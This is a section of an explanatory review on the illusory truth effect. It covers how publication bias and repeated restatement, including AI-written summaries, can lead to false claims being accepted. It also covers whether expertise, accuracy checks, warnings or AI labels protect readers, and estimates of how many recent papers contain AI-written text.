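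### How a false claim becomes accepted

The fourth view assumes that test results reach the people who need them. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled what happens when many results go unpublished. In their model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. Each test comes out positive with probability α if the claim is false, and negative with probability β if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' theorem after each published result, without allowing for the missing negatives, until they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

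For a false claim, the share of published results that support it is:

α ÷ [α + (1 − α)ρ]

Suppose that 5% of tests of a false claim come out positive (α = 0.05), and that journals publish every positive result but only 5% of negative ones (ρ = 0.05). Out of 1,000 tests, journals would publish on average 50 positive results and 47.5 of the 950 negative ones. About 51% of the published results would then support the claim, even though 95% of the tests contradicted it.

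An even split convinces readers that the claim is true, because they expect a false claim to produce a positive result only one time in 20 and so treat each positive result as strong evidence. If tests miss 40% of true effects (β = 0.4), a positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 12, while a negative one divides them by only 0.95 ÷ 0.4, or about 2.4. Five positive results and four negative ones therefore raise a reader's belief from 50% to above 99.9%. A reader who knew that journals had published only one in 20 negative results would conclude from the same nine papers that the odds were about 2,000 to 1 against the claim.

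Nissen and colleagues found that, with these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim is likely to be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Below that level, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because each new publication tends to raise belief further. True claims are almost always accepted. The problem is worse if researchers try several analyses and report the one that works, because the real false positive rate is then higher than readers think. If it is 25% when readers assume 5%, false claims can be accepted even when journals publish everything.

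The assumption about missing negatives is pessimistic but not absurd. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. At those rates, about 30% of the published results on a false claim would support it. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* reports that in 2010, over 92% of papers in psychology and psychiatry claimed support for their hypothesis. That high share surely reflects, in part, a preference for testing ideas that are likely to be true.

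The assumption that readers don't account for missing results is too strong. Forecasters in the replication markets did discount weak evidence, but by 14 points too little. Real researchers probably fall between the model's naive readers and a reader who knows exactly which results journals left out.

The model contains only original results. To illustrate the effect of restatements, suppose that writers, with or without AI, restate each positive result four times and never restate a negative one. The 50 positive results become 250 texts, while the published negative results remain at 47.5, so 84% of the texts support the false claim. For a reader who counts every text as a separate test, this has the same effect as cutting the share of negative results that journals publish from 5% to 1%. A field that published 25% of its negative results, enough to be fairly safe in the model, would look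 to that reader like one that published 5% with no restatements.

The harm in this illustration comes entirely from the imbalance. If writers restated negative results as often as positive ones, support would stay at 51% of texts. Nobody has measured the imbalance for AI-written text, but Greenberg's citation network shows that authors favoured supportive papers long before language models, which have since made it much easier to restate a claim.

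Nissen and colleagues also describe how fields can recover. When nearly everyone believes a claim, a negative result is surprising and so easier to publish. This seems to have happened in evolutionary ecology with the idea that animals prefer symmetrical mates. The first papers all reported strong links between symmetry and attractiveness or mating success, but later ones increasingly found none. In a version of the model where the share of negative results that journals publish rises with belief in the claim, false claims become accepted much less often, though the risk remains.

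Restatement weakens this mechanism too. When belief in a false claim is at 90%, journals in this version publish about 90% of negative results, and only 5.5% of new publications support the claim. If writers restate each positive result four times, the share of supporting texts rises to about 23%. With the error rates used above, a reader who counts every text will lose confidence in the claim only if that share is below about 26%. The field would still correct itself, but so slowly that a run of chance positive results could reverse the correction.

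## Whether expertise in a subject protects

How quickly a field corrects itself depends heavily on its specialists, who review the papers, run the tests and write the summaries that others rely on. The first two views differ on whether repetition sways specialists, but the experiments behind them mostly tested students and members of the public. Psychologists have rarely compared how repetition affects people who know a subject and people who don't, and the results conflict.

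### Four older studies

Srull found in 1983 that repetition had a smaller effect on people who rated themselves as experts on cars. In 2006, Parks and Toth also found a smaller effect for advertising claims about brands that participants knew. Two other studies found the opposite. In *The generality of the relation between familiarity and judged validity* (1989), Arkes, Hackett and Boehm reported that repetition did not raise ratings on topics that people said they knew little about. In 1994, Boehm found a larger effect among psychology students judging statements from their own subject.

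| Study | Who or what counted as knowledgeable | Effect of repetition with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Srull (1983) | People who called themselves car experts | Smaller |
| Arkes and colleagues | Subjects that people said they knew about | Larger |
| Boehm (1994) | Students of psychology | Larger |
| Parks and Toth (2006) | Brands that participants knew | Smaller |

None of these measures captures anything close to the expertise of a working researcher. Two rely on self-reports, a psychology student is only a beginner, and someone who knows a brand may have done little more than see it in a shop.

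The statistical evidence is also weak, because it takes far more data to compare two effects than to detect one. Suppose an experiment needs 30 people to detect the effect of repetition reliably. A comparison of experts with novices would then need about 480 people, 16 times as many, to detect that expertise halves the effect. The average sample in the studies that Henderson and colleagues mapped was 153. The result from Arkes and colleagues calls for particular caution because an experiment can easily detect an effect in one set of subjects and miss it in another when the true effects are the same.

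Sonnenschein (2022) tried to explain the conflict in a master's thesis, *The Role of Knowledge and Overconfidence in a Field on the Illusory Truth Effect*. Participants read statements about economics and medicine, took a quiz on both fields, and then rated those statements along with new ones. A little familiarity with a field seemed to strengthen the effect, while greater familiarity seemed to weaken it. Overconfidence, which was most common among newcomers, seemed to strengthen it further. If that is right, the older studies may have disagreed because some tested beginners and others tested people who knew more. But a single student project is too little evidence to establish that the effect rises and then falls with familiarity.

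### Knowing the answer and knowing the subject

A better explanation is that the four studies mixed specific knowledge with related knowledge. A structural engineer who knows the density of steel has specific knowledge, and can reject a wrong figure however often it appears. The same engineer may have only related knowledge about whether a new coating will still protect a bridge in thirty years. That knowledge helps the engineer understand a claim about the coating, but isn't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

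Someone who knows cars or a brand well may have known whether some advertised claims were correct, but a psychology student can understand a statement about memory research without knowing the result. This difference would explain why knowledge appeared to protect people in some studies and not in others. It remains a hypothesis, because a person's self-rating or degree course doesn't show which statements they could have identified as true or false.

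Related knowledge might also increase the effect. According to the referential theory, a statement seems true when its parts fit together in memory, and a specialist has more ideas for a new claim to connect with. Specialists probably also think harder about claims in their own field. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which repetition had a larger effect after people had written about how a statement related to themselves than after they had only noted its position. However, a specialist who thinks hard about a claim may also be checking it, and in other experiments the effect disappeared when people judged a statement's truth on first reading it.

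Professional experience doesn't guarantee knowledge of related facts, even when they are settled and easy to look up. Hassan and Barber cite a survey in which 48% of British teachers and 46% of Dutch teachers believed the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. The survey can't show that repetition caused this belief.

### Claims at the edge of research

At the edge of research, all specialists are like the engineer judging the new coating. Nobody knows yet whether a proposed mechanism is real or a promising method will work on larger problems, so they have no answer to recall. The dispute over whether knowledge or fluency comes first matters little here, because the two models differ only when people have an answer to recall.

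Statements of opinion are the nearest laboratory equivalent, since they have no correct answer to remember. In their first experiments, Arkes and colleagues showed people a list of 108 statements and, a week later, a second list that mixed old statements with new ones. Repetition raised ratings of opinions as well as factual claims. In *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Riesthuis and Woods (2024) also found an effect on opinions.

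Open research questions differ somewhat from opinions because specialists can reason about them. A chemist may notice that a claimed reaction would release more energy than the ingredients contain, which refutes the claim as surely as a remembered fact would. More often, related knowledge only makes a claim more or less likely. Suppose a specialist gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and an outsider gives it 50%. If the claim is false, the specialist is closer to the truth, but repetition could still raise both estimates. Judging claims well and resisting repetition are separate abilities, so a study of experts has to measure both.

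### A test on working professionals

The closest test on working professionals did measure both. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, studied employees of TaskUs, most of them in India and the Philippines. The company reviews posts for large technology firms. Former moderators had told a journalist that the material they reviewed gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust, but nobody had tested whether exposure was the cause.

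In the first experiment, 199 moderators took part during their working day. They rated 16 headlines about COVID-19 for interest, did an unrelated task, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines were true. The moderators rated 45.3% of the new headlines and 48.5% of the repeated ones as true, and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines. On the rating scale, they scored true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones, while repetition added only 0.10 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). The effect of repetition was almost unchanged after allowing for job experience, education and other characteristics.

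Lin and colleagues also tested the general public in both countries. Among people who first rated how interesting the headlines were, repetition raised accuracy ratings of false headlines by 0.11 points in India and 0.12 in the Philippines. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, the corresponding rise was 0.09. Reviewing content for a living gave no obvious protection, but the interval for the moderators ran from 0.01 to 0.18, so the experiment cannot rule out that their work halved the effect.

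Other researchers, including Zajdler and Schnuerch, have described these participants as professional fact checkers, which overstates their expertise. Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, which often doesn't require checking whether a claim is true. The participants were not medical specialists either. The result shows that practice reviewing dubious content is not enough to prevent the effect, but it doesn't show how an epidemiologist would judge the same headlines.

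No comparable experiment on practising scientists, doctors, journalists or forecasters seems to have been published, though one may exist. Claims that repetition sways experts, or that expertise protects them, are therefore extrapolated from studies of students, members of the public and these moderators.

### Whether some people are harder to sway

Intelligence and a careful style of thinking don't seem to protect people from the effect of repetition on belief. The largest investigation, by De keersmaecker and colleagues in 2020, found no relationship between the size of the effect and cognitive ability, the desire for firm answers, or performance on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. A questionnaire measure of rational thinking was related to the effect in two of four experiments, but the direction was inconsistent, and the relationship disappeared when the team combined the results.

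Other studies have found relationships that later ones did not confirm. One reported a slightly smaller effect among sceptical people. Another found a larger effect among people who enjoy thinking hard, but only if nobody had warned them about false claims. A second experiment in the same series did not clearly repeat that finding. The role of age is just as uncertain. In one study, older adults resisted repeated claims that they knew to be false, but in Parks and Toth's experiment, age made no difference to the effect on advertising claims.

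These results may conflict because a person's susceptibility is hard to measure. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, with different statements each time. The average effect was steady, with repetition raising ratings by 0.19 points on a six-point scale in the first session and 0.18 in the second. But the size of a person's effect in the first session barely predicted its size in the second. The correlation was 0.04, and 0.12 in a similar experiment with 116 students, which is too low to identify who is most susceptible.

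Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies to find out when individual differences are measurable. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, γ, which divides the true variation between people in the size of the effect by the random variation in each person's answers. If each person judges L repeated and L new statements, the reliability of their individual scores is:

reliability = γ² ÷ (γ² + 2/L)

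Reliability here means the correlation expected if the same people repeated the experiment under identical conditions. The ratio varied greatly between studies.

| Signal-to-noise ratio (γ) | Reliability with 20 repeated and 20 new statements | Statements of each kind needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (lowest) | 0.01 | about 8,900 |
| 0.41 (median) | 0.63 | 48 |
| 0.81 (highest) | 0.87 | 13 |

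Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If resistance to repetition had a true correlation of 0.3 with some ability, a study that measured resistance with a reliability of 0.1 would find a correlation of about 0.09 on average, even if it measured the ability perfectly. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise, but it would still average about 0.09 rather than 0.3.

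Having only 20 statements of each kind can't fully explain the low correlations that Calio and colleagues found, although Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect it was the cause. Calio and colleagues also split each session's statements into halves and compared people's scores on the two. The scores should have correlated at about 0.46 at the median signal-to-noise ratio, but the four estimates in the first experiment ranged from −0.15 to 0.11. That experiment also followed much of the advice that Zajdler and Schnuerch now give, since it tested a general sample online within one session and had people sort the statements by topic.

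The best evidence for lasting differences comes from a preprint by De keersmaecker and colleagues, who collected 108,600 judgments over five sessions and found that some people were consistently more susceptible than others. Plausibly, such differences exist and most experiments are too short to detect them. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite newer analyses that contradict an earlier finding that repetition truly lowers some people's ratings.

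Zajdler and Schnuerch found that people hardly differed in how much repetition affected them when nearly all participants knew whether the statements were true or false. The typical variation between people was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.32 for statements that almost nobody knew. This fits the idea that specific knowledge limits the effect for almost everyone, although ratings crowded near the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern. A journal can't yet pick reviewers who are resistant to repetition, and a reviewer's intelligence or careful reasoning doesn't guarantee resistance.

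### The feeling of having known it already

Specialists can also be wrong about which facts they know. In the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach, people claimed to have already known statements they had just read. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports that participants in two of the four experiments had to say where they had learned each fact they claimed to know, such as from a book or television. This might have exposed the mistake, but they rarely withdrew the claim. Some credited a trustworthy source even when they had read the statement in a source they considered untrustworthy.

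People who read a great deal could be especially prone to misremembering where they learned a claim. When specialists remember a fact about their field, they usually did read it in a paper, so they can easily assume this even when it is wrong. Someone who sees a claim in an AI summary in March may remember it in June as an established result from the literature. If the same person then reviews a manuscript that makes the claim, the false memory will seem like independent support for it.

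The mistake would also make specific knowledge harder to tell apart from related knowledge. A specialist with only related knowledge of a claim may come to feel that the answer is already known and stop looking for evidence. But the participants in these experiments judged trivia, such as which way a koala's pouch opens. Specialists often remember who made a discovery and how. This might help them notice that a claim has no such history, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

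### An experiment on researchers

An experiment could settle much of this by testing specialists from two unrelated fields on claims from both. Researchers might recruit 200 immunologists and 200 soil scientists, each with a doctorate and at least five years of research experience. Every participant would be an expert on half the claims and an outsider on the other half, so differences in intelligence, motivation or use of the rating scale could not explain the result.

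The most important claims would be ones that no participant could already know to be true or false. The organisers could take these from other laboratories' finished but unpublished experiments, and state half of the results correctly and half in reverse. Each field would supply 48 such claims, along with 24 falsehoods that most of its specialists could correct. A month earlier, participants would answer questions about the relevant facts, which would measure their specific knowledge without exposing them to the falsehoods.

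In the exposure phase, participants would read half of the claims in short research summaries and sort them by topic. After an unrelated task, they would estimate the probability that each of the 144 claims was true, from 0 to 100. The claims would rotate between participants so that each was new to half of them. The main outcome would be the effect of repetition on estimates for unpublished claims in a participant's own field, minus the same effect in the other field.

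Four hundred specialists should be enough to detect protection that removed between a quarter and a half of the effect, but the experiment might miss anything weaker. Zajdler and Schnuerch's typical figures for variation are equivalent to about 25 points within people and 12.5 points between people on this scale. If a person's susceptibility in one field correlates at 0.5 with their susceptibility in the other, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 points. The average effect in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues corresponds to roughly 5 to 9 points, depending on how much ratings vary.

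If repetition increased belief in unpublished claims equally in both fields, but hardly increased belief in falsehoods that specialists could correct, then researchers would be protected by knowing the relevant facts but not by related knowledge. A larger effect on unpublished claims in their own field would support Arkes and Boehm, and would mean that specialists are most easily swayed on the open questions they care about. A smaller effect would show that expertise protects people even when they don't know the answer. The analysis would have to compare claims that the two groups found about equally plausible when new, since an expert's very low ratings could hide a real shift in belief.

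Participants could also divide a real sum of money between replications of the claims they most wanted tested, which would show whether repetition affects decisions as well as ratings. The organisers could then ask whether they had known each unpublished result before the experiment and, if so, where they had learned it. Since nobody outside the original laboratories could have known these results, the organisers could count almost every "yes" as a false memory.

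## Whether checking, warnings and AI labels undo the effect

Specialists who don't know the answer to an open question might judge whether each claim is true when they first see it, heed a warning that some claims are false, or look for a label showing that a language model wrote the text. The evidence is strongest for judging claims at first reading, although the protection may last only days.

### Judging truth at first reading

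Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at g = 0.47 when people read the statements passively the first time (73 results) and 0.42 when they did a task unrelated to truth, such as rating interest (213 results). When people judged the truth of each statement at first reading, the effect was only 0.10 (78 results, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.23). Other differences between the studies don't seem to explain this gap, because it remained when the team controlled for them.

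*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports two large experiments that compared simply reading claims with judging whether they were true. Participants saw 60 claims about products from invented brands, each labelled "Advertising", labelled "Study" or left without a source. After about a minute of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones, all unlabelled. In the first experiment, 527 people only read the claims at first, and later rated them as truer than the new ones. In the second, 519 people judged the truth of each claim as they read it, and their later ratings of old and new claims did not differ significantly.

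Judging accuracy first also protects professional content moderators. In the second experiment by Lin and colleagues, repetition raised moderators' ratings of false headlines if they had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but lowered the ratings by about 0.06 points if they had first rated accuracy. Both groups did the same job, so the difference came from the question they answered as they read.

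Checking also reduces the effect on true claims. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, a study of news headlines, reports that after people had rated headlines for interest, repetition raised average ratings by 0.22 points for true headlines and 0.07 for false ones. After they had rated headlines for truth, the rises were 0.05 and 0.02. People who had checked still rated repeated true headlines almost as highly, at 2.81 on average, compared with 2.87 for people who hadn't.

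Bell and colleagues consider two explanations for the protection. People may store a verdict of "true" or "false" with each statement and later recall it instead of relying on ease of reading. Or they may notice how trustworthy the whole set of statements was and discount everything they remember from it. In that case, people who had judged mostly advertising claims should have rated repeated claims lower than new ones, but they did not. The results fit the first explanation better. People rated the advertising claims slightly lower than the others at first reading and again at test.

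Stored verdicts might also explain why, in Shechter and Klauer's work, helpful cues made facts easier to recall but did not reduce the effect of repetition. A cue supplies a relevant fact but no verdict on the statement. Isenbart and Nadarevic, in *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, are testing whether decision inertia, the tendency to repeat an earlier decision, accounts for the protection. If it does, someone who wrongly accepts a claim at first reading will also tend to accept it again.

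### How long the protection lasts

If recalling their earlier verdicts protects people, the protection should fade as they forget those verdicts. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no effect of repetition ten minutes after people first judged whether statements were true, but found one after a week. Ye and colleagues conclude that the protection disappears after about two days.

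One of the two papers they cite for this, by Brashier and colleagues, reports more complicated results. Its Experiment 4, with 89 students, repeated Experiment 3 with two days between the exposure and test phases. The table shows how much repetition raised ratings on a six-point scale in each experiment.

| First task | Time until test | Falsehoods students could correct | Falsehoods they could not |
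|---|---|---|---|
| Rating interest | None | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Rating truth | None | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Rating interest | 2 days | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Rating truth | 2 days | −0.09 | 0.17 |

Neither negative figure differs significantly from zero. Judging whether statements were true protected students from falsehoods they could correct, and still did so two days later. It didn't protect them from falsehoods they couldn't correct, even in the same session. A possible reason is that judging a statement about leopards brings the cheetah to mind, and people remember that connection longer than they remember a verdict of true or false.

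The lack of protection for unknown falsehoods conflicts with the results of Bell and colleagues, whose participants couldn't have known anything about the invented brands. The students had 100 verdicts to remember and Bell's participants had 60, which may have mattered, but nobody has tested this directly. The conflict matters for research communities because nobody can yet correct claims at the edge of a field from memory. Judging those claims unaided at first reading might help only briefly or not at all.

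### Warnings and signs that a claim is false

A general warning requires much less effort from readers than judging every claim, but seems to reduce the effect less. Ye and colleagues compared studies with and without a warning that some statements might be false. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the exposure phase and 0.44 without one, but this difference was not reliable after they controlled for other features of the studies. The effect was 0.38 with a warning before the test phase and 0.37 without one.

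These comparisons are weak evidence that warnings never work. For the exposure phase, 44% of the results came from studies that didn't make clear whether participants were warned, and for the test phase, 71% did. Ye and colleagues also set out to exclude interventions designed to reduce the effect, so their result mainly concerns routine notices in the instructions. They cite studies in which explaining the illusory truth effect reduced it. Brashier and colleagues cite work by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz in which a notice about false claims halved the effect.

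A warning can also fail because people don't think it applies to them. They tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments of truth, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note.

Information about a particular statement works better. When a cue in the exposure phase indicated that a statement was false, the average effect in the meta-analysis was −0.18, meaning people later rated the statement as less true than a new one. Without such a cue, the effect was 0.43. The −0.18 average is based on 40 estimates, and the figures for each type of cue are based on far fewer.

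| Cue that the statement was false | Change in the effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at the end of the exposure phase | −1.12 | 7 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| An unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| A qualifier such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| A label such as "false" or "disputed" | 0.04 | 5 |

The figures appear to be changes from the effect without a cue. Their average, weighted by the number of results, is about −0.7, close to the overall adjusted difference of −0.66 between false cues and no cue.

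The label result is the least expected, and its interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38. The average may also obscure differences between label wordings. Ye and colleagues describe earlier findings that the label "disputed by a third-party fact-checker" had little impact, while the plainer label "false" eliminated the effect. The meta-analysis has only five results on labels, too few to show whether labels fail in general or only when they are vague.

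Knowing that a source is unreliable helps only if readers remember the source or have already lowered their opinion of the claim. Bell and colleagues made their "Advertising" label hard to miss, with white letters on bright red. Yet when people had only read the claims, they later rated the advertising claims about as true as the rest (the difference fell just short of statistical significance, p = 0.052). A higher share of advertising doesn't seem to make readers more careful either, since the effect was similar whether 20% or 60% of the claims came from adverts. In the larger experiment described earlier, by contrast, repetition had less effect when most of the statements were false. This may be because advertising claims can be true, so a high share of them gives readers less reason to doubt what they have read.

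### Paying people to be right

Perhaps participants rely on familiarity because nothing depends on their answers. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested this by paying for correct answers. They showed 321 people 60 statements, then asked them to judge those and 60 new ones true or false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, so a perfect score would earn 12 euros. The stakes were half as large for a second group, and a third received no bonus.

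The highest-paid group spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each answer, compared with 3.8 seconds without a bonus. But they were no more accurate, and payment barely changed the effect of repetition. Repetition raised "true" answers by 13.4 percentage points without a bonus and 12.1 points with one, a difference at the edge of statistical significance in an unplanned analysis.

Extra effort may have failed because participants had little to recall. They called 59% of the true statements true, but also 55% of the false ones. The bonus also applied only to judgments in the test phase, and participants learned how it worked after they had read the statements, too late for it to make them read more critically.

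Forgetting the bonus doesn't seem to explain such failures. According to Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), Brashier worried that participants in an incentive study had forgotten about a $1 bonus after being reminded of it only once. She repeated the study with frequent reminders, and the results didn't change.

Instructions meant to motivate people have failed to reduce the effect of repetition even when people probably knew the answers. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* describes an experiment with this result, in which 668 people rated false claims about commonly known facts. Having to decide whether each claim is true seems to reduce the effect more than wanting to be accurate does.

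### Remembering that a model wrote it

Readers who distrust AI-written text could discount its claims only if they remembered which claims came from it. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues tested this in *Who—or What—Told You?* (2026) with 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50. Participants imagined preparing for a pub quiz and read short descriptions of six websites. Three of the sites, including ChatGPT, offered AI-written content, and the other three, including an online encyclopedia, offered human-written content. Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites.

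After an unrelated task, participants took a surprise memory test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones, and participants had to say whether each was new or which site it had come from. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI supplied it, will guess one of the AI sites, while someone who remembers neither will often guess a human-written site. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these kinds of memory from lucky guesses.

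| What people remembered | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement was old or new | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| The exact website, if they recognised the statement | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Whether the site was AI- or human-written, if they had forgotten the exact one | 0.00 | 0.12 |

People remembered the statements well, but almost never remembered that an AI had supplied them. When the model's estimates are multiplied together, the overall chance of recognising a statement and knowing which kind of site it came from was about 1% for AI-written sites and 13% for human-written ones.

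The estimates for the two kinds of site, 0.00 and 0.12, are not reliably different, since their standard errors are 0.06 and 0.05. Metzger and colleagues also caution that memory for all the sources was poor. Participants may have paid no attention to the websites, in which case the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. Nobody had asked them to learn the sources, and the statements were trivia with nothing at stake. The team plans a follow-up study with more noticeable sources.

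Even so, people often read as they did in the study, looking for information without expecting to need its source later. The claims stay familiar after readers forget where they came from, which makes false agreement harder to detect. A reader who noticed that five summaries were AI-written might later remember only that the claim appeared in five places.

### Whether AI labels make text less convincing

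In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label helps at the moment of reading. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

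The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and adding an AI label changed that shift by only 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might therefore have removed up to about a sixth of the messages' influence, but probably not more. Participants had noticed the labels, since 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Labels didn't reliably change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

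Several features of the experiment may have made the label less effective than it would be elsewhere. The label described the model as an expert, and the team had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people hold firm views. The data are from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. Most importantly for the illusory truth effect, the experiment measured how much a message persuaded people and did not test the effect of repeating it.

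Other studies have found that labels do reduce trust. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. In another experiment, disclosing that AI wrote the messages made little difference when they were tailored to the reader's personality. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers distrusted labelled headlines, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. That assumption could be badly wrong for a research paper, since the same label might be applied to an invented result and to a real experiment that a model helped to write up.

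The same headline study also cites earlier work in which marking only some false news stories as false made people more inclined to believe the unmarked ones. If a journal or forum labels only the AI text it detects, readers might likewise trust the rest too much.

Labels have had clearer effects on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an AI-made image lowered belief in the claim it implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is probably because a photograph is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

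People also find images more credible when they have seen them before. In a Registered Report, *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed people genuine and AI-made images and later asked how credible these and new images were. Repetition increased credibility for both genuine and AI-made images, and the result was consistent across many types of image. A label therefore lowers belief while a second viewing raises it, but neither study tested them together.

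### Skimming abstracts and reviewing papers

Skimming fifty abstracts for relevance is much like the task of study participants who rate statements for interest, while reviewing a paper is closer to judging whether each statement is true. If ratings vary as much as in the month-long study by Henderson and colleagues, the meta-analysis's averages correspond to a rise of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for a researcher who is skimming and 0.1 for one who is reviewing.

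The comparison holds only for the claims a reviewer judges. Reviewers concentrate on a paper's own results, but its introduction may contain dozens of background statements that they read only for context. Reviewers are no better protected than someone skimming for those statements, which are probably the ones that recur most often from paper to paper.

With little extra time, skimmers could protect themselves against errors they can recognise. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, people took 5.6 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was. At 1.5 extra seconds per claim, checking four claims in each of fifty abstracts would add five minutes. Claims that the reader can't assess from memory take far longer to check, because someone has to open the paper and look at the evidence.

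Reviewers also write down their verdicts and reasons. If the protection fades because people forget what they decided, a written note could make it last, provided they reread it when the claim comes up again. None of these experiments let participants keep notes.

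## Whether AI-written text has changed research and researchers' beliefs

How much researchers need protection from repeated claims depends partly on how much of what they read comes from language models. Many teams have estimated that amount since 2024. Far fewer have studied whether AI-written text repeats particular claims, and there is very little evidence on whether it has changed what researchers believe.

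### How many papers contain AI text

Estimates for biomedical papers published in 2025 range from 12% to 77%, mainly because researchers count different things.

The low figure comes from Richard She's *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), a search for passages written by a model. The study ran Pangram, a commercial detector that scores a paper in chunks of several hundred words, on papers from 13 journals. Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the 2025 papers. Most of the flagged papers contained only a few such passages, and 6 of 5,077 papers appeared to be AI-written throughout. Pangram classified all 1,000 papers in a comparison sample from 2021 as human-written.

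The high figure comes from *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, in which Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) looked for any trace of a model's help, including light editing. They tracked 379 words that became more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. One of them, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the earlier trend. Even if models put "these" in every abstract they helped with, 33% of those abstracts would have contained it anyway, so only the other 67% would add to the count. To produce the 17-point rise, models must therefore have helped with at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of all abstracts.

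That is a minimum, because models don't put "these" into every abstract they edit. If the set of words is large enough, nearly every AI-edited paper will contain at least one of them, so the minimum approaches the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues used this method on full papers and estimated that 77% of those from 2025, and 89% of those from December 2025, showed signs of AI help.

The method depends on knowing how people would have written without language models. In one part of the analysis, 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed list, up from 83% in 2022, and the estimated share written with AI help was 68%. These figures imply that about 84% of papers would have contained such a word even without AI. If this human baseline were actually 90%, the estimated share would fall to 50%. The team tested the method on simulated data and recovered the correct share to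 within two percentage points, but they treated the baseline as known, so the test did not cover errors in it.

People pick up models' vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common in unscripted podcast conversations after ChatGPT's release. If the same has happened in writing, some papers containing these words were written without a model's help. Other authors now avoid the best-known words, which would lower the estimate of AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues think that both effects are small, and note that over 70% of respondents to a publisher's survey in 2025 said they used AI to help with writing.

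Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, dealt with the uncertainty more openly by extending the human baseline in three ways. Their main estimate for 2025 was 54%, but another baseline gave about 80%, and no check gave less than 36%. Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, also used word frequencies and found signs of AI influence in 57% of 2025 articles from four large publishers, up from 12% in 2023.

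Detectors give lower figures outside biomedicine too. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*, ran the detector Pangram on abstracts from arXiv, the main server for papers not yet peer reviewed. It flagged 23% of ordinary computer science research papers from 2025 and 43% of reviews and position papers in the field. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, applied a different detector to 11,954 published philosophy papers.

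| Study | Papers | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard She | Biomedicine, 2025 | At least one passage flagged as AI-written | 12% |
| Noichl | Philosophy, 2026 | Text above a detector's threshold | about 12% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science, 2025 | Abstracts of ordinary papers flagged as AI-written | 23% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy, 2025 | AI-linked vocabulary | 54% |
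| Siler | Four publishers, 2025 | AI-linked vocabulary | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedicine, 2025 | AI-linked vocabulary | 77% |

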